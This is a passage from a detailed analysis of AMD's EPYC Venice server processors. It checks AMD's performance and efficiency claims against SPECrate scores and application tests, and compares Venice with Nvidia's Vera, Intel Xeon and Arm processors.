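| OpenAI | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026, out of six in total | First racks online |
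| Oracle | 50,000 GPUs, beginning in the third quarter of 2026 | First racks online |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | First racks online |
| Meta | Gigawatt-scale deployment | First racks online |
| Microsoft | No size in AMD's announcements | First racks online |

AMD published the plans for OpenAI and Oracle with its third-quarter 2025 results (AMD, 2025). AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) gives the plans for Anthropic and Meta.

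By this measure, the first deliveries were roughly on time. In July, The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that shipments would begin by the end of the third quarter; OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online in the fourth. The Next Web gave a later schedule, with engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. Su's statement contradicts this for the GPUs, but AMD could still need until then to produce complete racks in volume.

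Su did not say how many racks were running. Oracle's order alone requires almost 700 racks and 12,500 Venice processors, so a few working racks would be a small part of it. Racks that are online may also still be in customer testing. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026), citing Reuters, reported on 4 November that Meta was testing early systems.

Other buyers will depend on server makers and cloud providers. Su expected HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro to begin shipping Helios in the fourth quarter. AMD (2026) named smaller cloud companies such as Vultr, Tensorwave and Cirrascale among those deploying it. Buyers who rent from one of them don't need to install a 3.2-tonne rack and its liquid cooling.

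AMD's customers plan to deploy about 3 gigawatts in 2027. At 245 kW per rack, that would be around 12,000 racks with 220,000 Venice processors and 3.5 million MRDIMMs. The real numbers will differ because cooling also takes power and some capacity may go to later racks. Still, demand on this scale could make high-frequency Venice models and MRDIMMs harder for other buyers to get. Techzine also notes that EPYC processors and Instinct GPUs compete for the same 2nm wafers.

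### Verano in Helios 500

AMD plans to replace Helios with Helios 500 in 2027. The new rack will combine MI500 GPUs, new network chips and Verano, the 72-core EPYC processor that uses LPDDR5X memory. GamesBeat's *AMD answers Nvidia’s Vera Rubin with AMD Helios AI platform* reported in July that Verano would arrive early in 2027, but AMD's schedule for the 9006 family now lists it for the second half of that year.

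Verano has fewer cores than the 96-core Venice, in line with AMD's advice for GPU hosts. If AMD keeps one processor for every four GPUs, each GPU will have 18 CPU cores instead of 24.

Verano can't be used to upgrade existing Helios trays because of its memory. A company that can't install a rack until late 2027 should ask for quotes on both generations, but one that needs the capacity sooner will have to choose Helios with Venice.

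## Testing the claim of 70 percent more performance and efficiency

According to AMD's own July figures, Venice met the November 2025 claim for performance but not for efficiency. AMD estimates that two 256-core EPYC 9996s do 1.79 times as much work as two 192-core EPYC 9965s, but only 1.49 times as much per watt. These ratios fall to 1.51 and 1.26 when the comparison uses the best official score for the 9965. In AMD's tests with real applications, the typical gain is about 1.6 times.

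### How SPECrate produces a score

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that maintains benchmarks, released a new version of its CPU suite in 2026. The integer part has 14 programs, including a chess engine, a database, a Python interpreter and two compilers. A result that SPEC (2026) published for a Supermicro server with two 9965s shows how a run works:

1. The server starts 768 copies of one program, one per thread, and waits for all of them to finish.
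2. The program's score is the number of copies times a fixed reference time, divided by the time the server took. The chess engine Stockfish took 321 seconds and scored 3,010. The compression program Zstandard took 723 seconds and scored 684.
3. The server runs every program three times, and the median counts.
4. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 14 program scores, in this case 1,210.

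A geometric mean limits how much any single program can affect the result. If one of the 14 became twice as fast, the overall score would rise by only 5 percent.

The older SPECrate 2017 works the same way with ten other programs. Scores from the two suites aren't comparable. A pair of 9965s has an official score of 1,210 on the newer suite and up to 3,240 on SPECrate 2017.

Supermicro ran each program three times, and the run times for each program differed by about 1 percent at most. A gap of 10 or 20 percent between two scores for the same processor therefore comes from how the testers set up their servers.

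### How settings change the score

The compiler, which translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor, can affect a benchmark score more than a new generation of hardware does. In April 2025, AMD estimated a pair of 9965s at 2,160 on SPECrate 2017 with GCC 13, a widely used free compiler. An official score from the month before was 3,230, or 50 percent higher. Server makers usually use AMD's own compiler, AOCC, for official runs on EPYC, which probably explains most of the difference.

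Supermicro also used AOCC, with settings that let the compiler rearrange a program's data in memory and optimize the whole program at once. Few companies build their own software this way, so most are unlikely to get all of the speed in an official score.

Power settings also affect performance. Supermicro chose power determinism with a 500 W limit, which lets a better-than-average processor run faster than it could in performance determinism.

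Memory bandwidth affects SPECrate because all the copies share it. With 384 copies per socket, each copy on a 9965 has 1.6 GB/s of bandwidth. With 512 copies on a 9996, each has 3.2 GB/s with MRDIMMs or 2 GB/s with RDIMMs. AMD's Venice estimate assumes MRDIMMs. If a fifth of the running time depended on bandwidth, RDIMMs would make the run 12 percent longer and reduce AMD's estimate from 4,900 to about 4,375.

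Supermicro also made several smaller adjustments. It tied each copy to a core, divided each processor's memory into four regions so that copies mostly used nearby memory, and turned off memory encryption. A cloud company that encrypts its customers' memory can't make that last change.

### What "estimated" means

SPEC requires companies to call a score an estimate unless it comes from a run that meets all of SPEC's rules. An estimate may come from running the whole suite on a finished server without submitting the result, or it may be calculated from a simulation.

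AMD doesn't specify whether its Venice figure is a projection or a measurement. According to the endnotes to AMD's July slides, the estimates rest on "engineering projections or measurements". AMD at least had the hardware for a measurement. According to Supermicro's disclosure, the programs for its January run on Turin were compiled on a server with two 256-core Venice processors.

A buyer can check much more in an official result, which lists the firmware version, every compiler option and the model number of the memory modules. Anyone with the same server can repeat the run. Buyers can look for official Venice scores in SPEC's public list of results. The list also has columns for measured energy, but these are blank for some Turin servers from Cisco and Dell.

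### Four baselines for one Venice score

AMD's July endnotes list a SPECrate 2017 score of 4,900 for a pair of 9996s. The gain over Turin depends on which 9965 score is the baseline. Efficiency in this table is the score divided by the processors' combined power rating, 1,200 W for Venice and 1,000 W for Turin.

| Score for two 9965s | Origin | Performance gain | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
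| 2,740 | AMD's own measurement, cited in July 2026 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| 3,100 | Official, October 2024 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| 3,230 | Official, March 2025 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| 3,240 | Official, May 2026 | 1.51 | 1.26 |

AMD cites both the lowest and the highest of these scores in the same set of endnotes. It uses 2,740 to calculate Venice's gain over Turin and 3,240 as the best published result for any server.

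Test settings listed in AMD's endnotes account for part of the difference. AMD tested the 9965 in performance determinism mode with the AOCC 5.0 compiler, while server makers competing for the highest score would normally choose power determinism and the newest compiler. Newer software can't account for most of the gap, because a server maker had already scored 3,100 in the month Turin went on sale, which is 13 percent above AMD's measurement. Later improvements added less than 5 percent. The power mode, the choice of processors and other tuning probably account for the rest, but AMD doesn't break it down.

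Memory is an unlikely cause. AMD lists twelve 64 GB modules for a server with 24 channels, but it probably means twelve per processor, which gives the same 1,536 GB that Supermicro installed. If the server had only twelve in total, that would be a serious handicap.

#### Which gain is more realistic

An advantage of the 1.79 figure is that AMD used the same power mode for both generations. But AMD used a newer compiler, AOCC 6.0, for Venice, so some of the gain may come from the compiler. Owners of Turin servers could get part of that improvement by recompiling their software, without buying anything.

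The figure of 1.51 is probably too low. It compares a preliminary estimate for Venice with the best result that server makers achieved after a year and a half of tuning Turin. Tuning will presumably raise Venice's score too. If its best official score is 18 percent above AMD's estimate, as Turin's was, it will be about 5,800, and the gain will again be 1.79.

An official Venice score of 5,508 would be 1.7 times Turin's best. Buyers can use that figure as a simple test of the performance claim when official scores appear.

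AMD's July estimate of 4,900 suggests that AMD either used a low internal score for Turin as its baseline in November 2025 or expected more from Venice then than it did in July. With the official Turin score of 3,100 as the baseline, "more than 1.7 times" would require more than 5,270. With 2,740, it would require more than 4,658, which the July estimate exceeds by 5 percent.

### SPECrate 2026 gives a more consistent answer

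In September 2026, AMD said the 9996 scored 78 percent higher than the 9965 on SPECrate 2026. The 9996 has a third more cores, so each core does about 34 percent more work. The gain per core agrees well with AMD's separate figures for IPC and clock speed.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* urges caution about the white paper with these results. AMD combined data from different sources and sometimes used different major versions of GCC. It also left out details of the setup, such as whether it ran the standard one copy per thread. The integer results date from July and used GCC 15.2.

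In July, AMD estimated a score of 2,070 for a pair of 9996s. If the 78 percent refers to this score, the pair of 9965s scored about 1,160 with GCC. Supermicro's official score of 1,210 with AOCC is only 4 percent higher, so the compiler seems to matter far less on the new suite than on the old one. Compiler developers have had nine years to tune for the 2017 programs and only months for the new ones.

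AMD's estimate of 2,070 for Venice is 1.71 times even the official Turin score of 1,210. This comparison puts Venice at a slight disadvantage, because AMD's compiler would probably raise its score too. SPECrate 2026 therefore supports the performance claim whichever Turin score a buyer uses, as long as AMD's estimate is right.

Efficiency on the new suite still improves by less than the claimed 70 percent. Because the power rating is 20 percent higher, 1.78 times the performance is only 1.48 times the work per watt, and 1.71 times the performance is 1.43 times the work per watt.

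### The gain at equal core counts

The 9996 has 64 more cores than the 9965, but many buyers don't want more cores. AMD's July endnotes include SPECrate 2017 estimates for two smaller Venice processors. The table compares these estimates with official Turin scores, using half of the pair's score for models tested in pairs.

| Processor | Cores | Score per processor | Score per core |
|---|---|---|---|
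| Turin 9965 | 192 | 1,620 | 8.4 |
| Turin 9755 | 128 | 1,425 | 11.1 |
| Venice 9996 | 256 | 2,450 (estimate) | 9.6 |
| Venice, 128 cores | 128 | 1,565 (estimate) | 12.2 |
| Venice, 96 cores | 96 | 1,350 (estimate) | 14.1 |

The official score for the 9755 comes from AMD's Chinese-language product page *領先業界的 AI 處理器*. The 128-core Venice processor must be the 9756, because AMD tested it with sixteen memory modules and the 9756 is the only 128-core model for SP7.

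By these figures, the 9756 is only 10 percent faster than the 9755. Both have 128 cores and a 500 W rating, but the 9755 has standard Zen 5 cores and the 9756 appears to have dense Zen 6c cores. As with the 9996, AMD's estimate may be too cautious. If the official score is 18 percent higher than the estimate, the gain will be 30 percent. Either way, a company that replaces 128 Turin cores with 128 Venice cores shouldn't expect 70 percent more performance.

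The gain looks better when moving from the 9755 to the 9996. With a score of 4,900, a pair of 9996s has 1.72 times the official score of a pair of 9755s, but each core does 14 percent less work than a 9755 core. The change suits an operator who rents out many small virtual machines better than one who pays for software by the core.

The 96-core Venice processor is the more interesting one for software licensed per core, because it reaches 95 percent of the 9755's score with three quarters of the cores. AMD estimates that two 96-core high-frequency processors would score 1,210 on SPECrate 2026, the same as the official score of two 9965s, which have twice as many cores. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD ran its 96-core processor at 600 W for this estimate, although it rates the high-frequency 96-core model at 500 W, so a server at the default setting may score somewhat less.

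### Why the efficiency claim falls short

By AMD's November 2025 definition, the score divided by the power rating, the July figures give these results:

- Venice: 4,900 / 1,200 W = 4.08 points per watt
- Turin: 2,740 / 1,000 W = 2.74 points per watt
- Gain: 4.08 / 2.74 = 1.49

The pair of 9996s would need a score of 5,590 at the same power rating to reach 1.7. AMD seems to have dropped the old figure without saying so. A chart in its July slides shows 1.4 times Turin's performance per watt for general-purpose servers. The "1.7" in the same chart refers to agents per watt, which AMD calculates from the number of threads.

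#### Could another Venice model reach it?

The 400 W 9956 is the only realistic candidate for a 70 percent gain in efficiency. A pair would need a score of 3,726, which is 76 percent of the 9996's score, to do 1.7 times as much work per watt as AMD's Turin baseline. AMD gives no SPECrate figure for the 9956. By the rough estimate in the section on choosing a model, its cores would keep 60 to 84 percent of their speed at the lower power, so it could meet or miss the target. It would have to keep 90 percent to reach the same gain over Turin's best official score, which is unlikely.

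None of the models on AMD's published list seems able to reach 1.7. The most promising after the 9996 is the 9736, which has 128 cores at 360 W. It would need a score of 1,677 on its own, but AMD expects only 1,565 from its 128-core SP7 processor, which is rated at 500 W and has higher clock speeds, twice the cache and twice as many memory channels.

#### Efficiency of the whole server

Processor power ratings leave out the rest of the server, and including it could raise or lower the efficiency gain. Suppose memory, fans and network cards use another 400 W in both servers. The Venice server then uses 1,600 W and the Turin server 1,400 W, so 1.79 times the performance gives 1.57 times the efficiency. If Venice's eight additional memory modules and stronger fans use 100 W more, the efficiency ratio falls to 1.47. Determining the actual gain for a particular server requires measuring power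 at the wall.

AMD also reports 0.329 points per dollar for the 9996 and 0.229 for the 9965, a ratio of 1.44. Both figures divide the score of two processors by the price of one, so the actual points per dollar are half as high, but the ratio is unaffected. With Turin's best official score, the ratio is 1.22.

### AMD's application tests

AMD's first comparisons between Venice and other processors can't serve as evidence for the claim, because AMD calculated Venice's figures by multiplying the 9965's results by an assumed 1.7. Campbell covered these June 2026 figures in *AMD claims huge CPU advantage over Nvidia’s “Vera” chips*. The July results are measurements, though AMD ran all the tests itself.

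| Test | Turin 9965 | Venice 9996 | Gain | Gain per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX web server, requests per second | 24.3 million | 28.8 million | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| NGINX in virtual machines | 24.9 million | 38.5 million | 1.54 | 1.29 |
| TPCx-AI, use cases per minute | 3,459 | 5,983 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| FAISS similarity search, queries per second | 472,079 | 751,453 | 1.59 | 1.33 |
| Enterprise tools, average of several tests | 3.87 million | 6.05 million | 1.57 | 1.30 |
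| Agent replay, average of five agents | 2.97 | 4.45 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| MySQL database in virtual machines | 25.2 million | 40.8 million | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| Redis database in virtual machines | 76.7 million | 124.1 million | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| FFmpeg video in virtual machines | 6.9 million | 10.6 million | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| OpenSSL encryption in virtual machines | 1.07 billion | 1.39 billion | 1.29 | 1.08 |
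| GPT-OSS-20B language model, tokens per second | 824 | 1,528 | 1.86 | 1.55 |

Only two of the eleven tests reach 1.7 times the performance, and the median is 1.57 times. None reaches 1.7 times the work per watt. The last column uses AMD's power ratings because AMD didn't publish how much power the servers used.

Memory explains part of the difference from SPECrate, because AMD used the slower RDIMMs for the virtual-machine and language-model tests. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the type of memory for the other tests.

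The two best results involve AI. TPCx-AI runs complete machine-learning jobs, from preparing data to using the trained model. GPT-OSS-20B is a language model that AMD ran entirely on the CPU, with 32 requests at a time. Its 1.86-fold gain is larger than the 1.67-fold increase in memory bandwidth with RDIMMs. The rest probably comes from the additional and faster cores, since one read of the model's weights can serve many requests.

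OpenSSL performance increases less than the number of cores. Encryption is mostly arithmetic on small amounts of data, so it benefits little from more cache or bandwidth. It also keeps every core busy, and the 9996 has less power available per core, at 2.3 W (600 W across 256 cores) compared with 2.6 W on the 9965. The cores may therefore have run at lower clock speeds than usual.

For the agent replay, AMD recorded the work of five types of agent and repeated it on each processor. The result is hard to interpret because it is an average without a unit, and it doesn't show how many agents a server can support or how long their users would wait. The ratio of 1.50 is still better evidence than AMD's thread count, which would imply a ratio of 1.33.

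The choice of Turin model matters here too. In the five tests for which Tom's Hardware lists both processors, the 9996 delivers between 1.61 times (NGINX) and 2.38 times (enterprise tools) the performance of the 128-core 9755. A claim that Venice more than doubles Turin's performance in some of these tests could therefore be true but omit that the 9996 has twice as many cores as the 9755.

### Why NGINX gained only 18 percent

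AMD's first test used NGINX, a program that sends web pages to browsers. The 9996 handled 1.18 times as many requests as the 9965 with 1.33 times as many cores, so each Venice core handled 11 percent fewer requests than a Turin core. By AMD's figures, the Venice core has a higher clock speed and does more work per cycle, so something other than the cores must have limited the server's performance.

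The second test supports this. AMD divided the server into virtual machines with eight virtual CPUs each and ran a separate copy of NGINX in each one. Turin's result rose by 2 percent and Venice's by 34 percent. Venice, the larger processor, had evidently been unable to use all of its cores in the first test.

A likely reason is the operating system. Sending a small file takes little calculation, and most of the work is accepting connections and moving network packets. The cores share some of the data structures for this work and have to wait for each other when changing them, so they spend more time waiting when a server has more cores. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so only a few cores share each set of data structures.

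The program that generates the requests could also have been the bottleneck, especially if it ran on the same processor. AMD's early firmware for Venice is another possibility. The published details don't allow a firm conclusion.

A real web server may fill its network connection long before either processor reaches full capacity. AMD's second test used a 1 KB file, so 38.5 million requests a second amount to 315 gigabits a second, not counting the headers sent with each file. A server with a 100-gigabit connection can send at most about 12 million such files a second, half of what the 9965 can handle. Its owner would gain nothing from Venice unless the network were faster or each request required more processing.

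### Tests by Tom's Hardware

Tom's Hardware published its own tests of the 9996 and the 9686F on 10 November 2026. It reports that a pair of 9996s, with 1,024 threads in total, is up to 93 percent faster than the previous generation. The tests cover SPEC, Python, memory, compression, rendering, Java, databases, scientific software and compiling. Its SPEC scores are also called estimates, but Tom's Hardware measured them on the processors rather than projecting them before the hardware was ready.

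Together, more cores, higher IPC and higher clock speeds would normally raise performance by about 80 percent. The best result is a gain of 93 percent, so it probably comes from a program that also benefits from the additional memory bandwidth or from Venice's new instructions.

"Up to" refers to the most favourable test, so the figure doesn't contradict AMD's lower application results. A buyer should use the result for the program most similar to their own. The test configurations are also worth checking for the Turin model, memory type, power limit and who supplied and set up the server.

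### How to run a comparison

A buyer can get a more useful answer from a few days with a test server than from any of these scores. The following procedure works for most server software:

1. Choose one or two programs that use most of your current servers' time, and record a typical hour of real requests or jobs.
2. Borrow a server with the exact Venice model and memory modules you plan to buy. Compare it with the Turin server you own or could buy instead.
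3. Fill every memory channel on both servers. Use the same operating system and software versions, and write down the power limit, determinism mode and SMT setting.
4. Run your existing software first. Then recompile it for each processor and run it again, so that you can separate the hardware's gain from the compiler's.
5. Send the requests from other machines over the network you will use in practice. Increase the load until the server completes no more work or responses become too slow.
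6. Keep each run going for at least half an hour, so that temperatures and clock speeds settle. Measure the power at the wall during the whole run.
7. Repeat each test three times and use the median. Record the slowest 1 percent of responses as well as the total.

Efficiency is the work done divided by the measured power. Suppose the Turin server completes 1,000 jobs an hour at 1,400 W and the Venice server completes 1,550 at 1,650 W. Venice does 1.55 times as much work and uses 1.06 watt-hours per job instead of 1.40, so it is 1.32 times as efficient.

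Turin servers would need 2,170 W to complete 1,550 jobs an hour, 520 W more than the Venice server. Over a year of constant use, the Venice server would save about 4,600 kWh, or $550 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Two 9996s cost $29,808 at list price, so lower electricity bills alone rarely justify replacing a working server. Efficiency is worth much more to a company that has run out of power in its data centre and would otherwise have to build or rent another one.

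Several mistakes can make such a comparison useless:

- **Mixing compilers.** AMD's 4,900 for Venice with AOCC is 2.27 times its GCC estimate for Turin, but much of that gain has nothing to do with the processor.
- **Dividing by the wrong power rating.** AMD's Chinese-language page gives a pair of 9965s 6.46 points per watt, because it divides their combined score by the rating of one processor. Next to the July figure of 4.08 for Venice, Turin would look more efficient. Calculated the same way as the Venice figure, its score is 3.23 points per watt.
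- **Running one copy of a program on the whole server.** Many programs can't use 512 threads. Several copies or virtual machines may do far more work in total, as they did with NGINX.
- **Relying on a small cloud instance.** Other customers may be using the same processor, and their work affects its clock speed, cache and memory bandwidth. An instance that occupies the whole server avoids this.

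## Comparing Venice with Nvidia, Intel and Arm processors

By AMD's figures, a 256-core EPYC 9996 does about twice as much work as the top processors from Nvidia and Intel, but it has two to three times as many cores. Per core, Nvidia's Vera is about 30 percent faster than the 9996, while AMD's 96-core model is about 20 percent faster than Vera. AMD's largest claimed advantages over Vera, 3.3 and 3.4 times, are based on AMD's estimate of Vera's performance, which it made without testing the chip.

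### The rivals

AMD lists most of the rivals' specifications in the endnotes to its July slides, and Nvidia publishes its own for Vera.

| Processor | Cores (threads) | Memory | Power rating | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9996 | 256 (512) | 1.6 TB/s | 600 W | Shipping since November 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 (176) | 1.2 TB/s | 250 to 450 W | Second half of 2026 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 (256) | 0.8 TB/s | 500 W | 2024 |
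| Intel Xeon 6990E+ | 288 (288) | DDR5, up to 8,000 million transfers a second on some models | 450 W | 2026 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 (136) | 0.8 TB/s | 300 W | Specifications public by July 2026 |
| Amazon Graviton5 | 192 (192) | Not given | Not given | In Amazon's cloud by July 2026 |

Vera comes in a single version with 88 cores. Nvidia uses it as the host in its GPU racks and also sells it for servers without GPUs, where it competes with most Venice models.

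Intel has two current lines. One, which includes the Xeon 6980P, has fast cores with two threads each. Its successor, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027. The other, Xeon 6+, has 144 to 288 smaller "efficiency" cores, which xpu.pub rates below AMD's dense Zen 6c cores in both instructions per clock and clock speed.

Like Vera, the other two processors use the Arm instruction set instead of x86. Arm has long licensed its designs to other companies and now has its own server processor, the AGI CPU. Amazon's Graviton5 is available only for rent, so companies can't buy it for their own data centres.

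### Nvidia's case for Vera

Nvidia argues that an AI agent works in sequence, waiting for the CPU each time it uses a tool. A faster core shortens each wait, while more cores only increase the number of agents that can run at once.

Nvidia's argument is strongest for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and learning from the results. If the model is learning to program, CPUs have to compile and test the code it writes. The training runs on a tight schedule, and Nvidia points out that some tests finish too late to influence the next step, so the work that went into them is wasted.

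Nvidia bases the rest of its case on three features of the design.

**Bandwidth per core.** Each Vera core gets up to 14 GB/s of memory bandwidth, roughly three times the figure Nvidia gives for traditional server processors. With MRDIMMs, a core in AMD's 9996 gets about half as much as a Vera core (6.4 GB/s), while a core in AMD's 96-core models gets more (17.1 GB/s). With ordinary RDIMMs, a core in the 96-core models gets 10.7 GB/s, less than a Vera core. Nvidia says Vera sustains over 90 percent of its peak bandwidth under load. A Venice processor with MRDIMMs would have to sustain 66 percent of its own peak to match 90 percent of Vera's.

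Nvidia's Vera has all 88 cores on one die with a shared 164 MB L3 cache, and smaller dies next to it handle memory and I/O. Every core is about the same distance from the cache and from memory, so operators don't have to plan which cores run which programs. On Venice, data moving between chiplets has to pass through an I/O die.

In Nvidia's tests with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a network, 32 Vera cores were 29.3 times as fast as one, according to ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU*. On an EPYC Turin processor, 32 cores were only a little over 10 times as fast as one. The Turin processor had eight cores per chiplet, so the 32 cores were spread over at least four chiplets. A dense Venice chiplet has 32 cores that share one cache, so the gap could be much smaller with Venice.

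Nvidia's Vera uses low-power LPDDR5X memory on replaceable modules. Nvidia puts the memory's power use at under 30 W, compared with well over 100 W for DDR5 and possibly more for MRDIMMs. Processor power ratings don't reflect this advantage. But Vera supports at most 1.5 TB of memory per processor, while Venice supports 4 TB.

Nvidia claims that Vera runs agent sandboxes up to 1.8 times as fast as x86 processors under full load. It doesn't name the x86 processor, but an earlier version of the claim, at 1.5 times, compared Vera with Turin and Xeon 6. Neither figure shows how Vera compares with Venice.

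### How AMD's claims against Vera changed

| Date | AMD's claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 3.3 times the work per rack | Estimates for both processors |
| June 2026 | 1.11 times per core (96-core Venice) | Estimates for both, SPECrate 2017 |
| July 2026 | 3.4 times the work of two Veras | SPECrate 2017, with an estimate for Vera |
| July 2026 | 1.70 times per core (96-core Venice) | SPECrate 2017, with an estimate for Vera |
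| July 2026 | 2.2 times the work of two Veras | SPECrate 2026, with Nvidia's own score |
| July 2026 | 1.2 times per core (96-core Venice) | SPECrate 2026, with Nvidia's own score |

#### June: 3.3 times per rack

AMD made the first claim in AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026), a blog post of 9 June. It explained the calculation in AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026):

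1. AMD took its older results for Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU, and multiplied them by 1.63 to estimate Vera. The factor is the average gain over Grace in tests by the Linux hardware site Phoronix.
2. It multiplied its results for Turin's 192-core 9965 by about 1.7 to estimate Venice.
3. It estimated that a two-processor Venice server needs 1.41 times as much power as a Vera server. A rack limited to 100 kW therefore holds only 0.71 times as many Venice servers.
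4. It multiplied the number of servers by the estimated work of each one.

The result ranged from 2.40 times Vera's work on SPECrate 2017 to 4.05 times on a relational database, with a geometric mean of 3.30.

The factor of 1.63 is a weak point because AMD applied it to all six workloads, although Phoronix had measured a different mix of programs. Vera has 22 percent more cores than Grace, and Nvidia claims up to 50 percent higher IPC. At the same clock speed, that would make Vera up to 1.83 times as fast as Grace. With this factor, AMD's 3.30 falls to 2.94. The factor for Venice varies by workload. Working backwards from AMD's results gives about 1.8 for SPECrate and 1.5 for Java.

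Roach (2026), in *AMD fires back at Nvidia*, warned readers to "Mind the footnotes on this one." But AMD kept using the estimate after June. Its July slides claim up to 3.3 times the performance per watt of Vera, and the endnote on this kind of comparison refers to the same 100 kW rack and method.

#### July: 3.4 times on SPECrate 2017

At the Venice launch, AMD estimated that two Nvidia Vera processors would score 1,459 on SPECrate 2017. AMD's score for two of its EPYC 9996 processors is 4,900, which is 3.36 times as high.

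AMD used AOCC for the Venice number but lists GCC 13 for the Vera number. AOCC scores for Turin are 27 to 50 percent higher than AMD's estimate with GCC 13. If Venice gains as much from AOCC, using the same compiler for both would reduce the ratio from 3.4 to between 2.2 and 2.6.

The compiler probably also explains why AMD's per-core claim rose. In June, AMD expected a 96-core Venice processor to do 1.11 times as much work per core as Vera on SPECrate 2017. In July, it claimed 1.70 times on the same benchmark. The second ratio is 53 percent higher, which is close to the largest difference between the AOCC and GCC compilers.

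#### July: 2.2 times on SPECrate 2026

On 21 July, Nvidia published a score of 925 for two Veras on the new SPECrate 2026, according to Quartz (2026). AMD then compared that score with its own estimates of 2,070 for two 9996s, which is 2.24 times as high, and 1,210 for two 96-core processors. That works out to 6.3 points per core for the 96-core model and 5.3 for Vera.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was 'very happy' to see Nvidia's Vera performance results* calculates a lead of 18.8 percent from these rounded values. The unrounded values give 19.9 percent, so AMD's "1.2x" is accurate. AMD vice president Ravi Kuppuswamy said the company had expected a lead of at least 10 percent and hadn't finished tuning.

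This is the best of AMD's three comparisons because Vera's score comes from Nvidia, which had every reason to make it high. Three things changed from the 3.4 claim:

- The benchmark is SPECrate 2026 instead of SPECrate 2017.
- Both companies used the same compiler, GCC 15.2.
- Nvidia's score from a pre-production Vera system replaced AMD's estimate.

AMD still compares a 256-core Venice at 600 W with an 88-core Vera at 450 W, so a large lead in total work is expected. In September, TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026) reported Venice's performance as 2.24 times Vera's in the text and "up to 3.4 times" in the headline. The 2.24 figure is the more useful one for buyers.

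#### Nvidia chose its comparison too

Nvidia compared Vera's score of 925 with 898 for two 128-core EPYC 9755s, a lead of 3 percent. ServeTheHome objects that the 9755 is not the fastest Turin model, either per core or in total. Official scores with AMD's compiler exceed 1,000 for pairs of 9755s and 1,200 for Turin's dense models. Nvidia also gave no separate floating-point results, which matter for simulations.

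But in single-threaded tests, Vera beat the EPYC 9755 on every integer program in the suite, and ServeTheHome expects it would still lead if the 9755 ran at 5 GHz.

Phoronix ran early independent tests on pre-production hardware and wasn't permitted to measure efficiency, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* notes that the EPYC in those tests had only 64 cores.

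In October, Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* found that Vera ran Python, the language of many agent tools, faster than Turin and Xeon 6. In November, Tom's Hardware tested Venice and concluded that the 96-core EPYC 9686F "outclasses" Vera. This supports AMD's claim to have the faster core, at least in its high-frequency models.

### One result, three rankings

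The SPECrate 2026 scores put the processors in a different order depending on the divisor. The table uses each processor's maximum power rating.

| Pair of processors | Score | Per socket | Per core | Per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9996 | 2,070 | 1,035 | 4.04 | 1.73 |
| 96-core Venice at 600 W | 1,210 | 605 | 6.30 | 1.01 |
| Vera | 925 | 463 | 5.26 | 1.03 |

The 9996 leads per socket and per watt but comes last per core. The 96-core Venice leads per core but comes last per watt. Vera leads on none of the three measures and comes last only per socket.

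A cloud company that rents out small virtual machines should look at the result per watt or per socket. A company that pays for software by the core, or whose users wait for a single agent, should look at the result per core.

Vera's performance-per-watt lead over the 96-core model is only 2 percent and may not be real. At the 9686F's normal rating of 500 W, a pair would beat Vera per watt as long as its score fell by less than 15 percent.

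Including memory power favours Vera. If memory uses 30 W per Vera processor and 150 W per Venice processor, and neither power rating includes it, the 9996's performance per watt drops from 1.68 to 1.43 times Vera's. The 96-core model at 600 W falls 16 percent behind Vera on the same measure.

### Racks filled with CPUs

Operators who run agents at scale can buy whole racks of CPUs without GPUs. Nvidia's rack holds 256 Vera CPUs and needs liquid cooling. In its July endnotes, AMD compares that rack with one of 256-core EPYC 9956s, the 400 W model missing from AMD's published list.

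| | Vera rack | EPYC 9956 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 | 168 |
| Cores | 256 × 88 = 22,528 | 168 × 256 = 43,008 |
| Threads | 45,056 | 86,016 |
| Estimated power | 185.1 kW | 137.5 kW |
| Cores per kilowatt | 122 | 313 |

The Venice rack has 1.91 times as many cores as the Vera rack and uses 74 percent of the power, so it has 2.57 times as many cores per watt. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison assumes that a core in a 400 W Venice processor is equal to a Vera core.

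Venice probably still wins on efficiency, but by much less than 2.57 times if we roughly estimate the work done. Based on the estimate in the section on choosing a model, the Venice cores would keep 60 to 84 percent of the 9996's speed at 400 W. A pair of 9956s would then score about 1,240 to 1,740 on SPECrate 2026. With 84 pairs of 9956s in one rack and 128 pairs of Veras in the other, the Venice rack would do 0.9 to 1.2 times as much work as the Vera rack, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as much per watt.

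AMD also models a denser rack with 192 processors of 256 cores each, or 49,152 cores. It needs 269 kW, 46 percent more than the Vera rack. If its processors match the 9996's speed, it does 1.68 times as much work as the Vera rack but only 15 percent more per watt.

Intel also has a rack, which Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* puts at 36,864 cores. That is above the density AMD projected in June for Venice, but AMD's July designs have more cores than Intel's rack, and each of their cores runs two threads.

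#### Why threads aren't agents

AMD's count of one agent per thread measures how many agents can run at once, but not how much they get done.

Suppose every agent runs the same test program, which takes 10 seconds on a Vera thread when the processor is fully loaded. The 9996 scores 2.02 per thread on SPECrate 2026, compared with 2.63 for Vera, so the program would take 13 seconds on a 9996 thread.

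- One Vera runs 176 agents and completes 17.6 tests per second.
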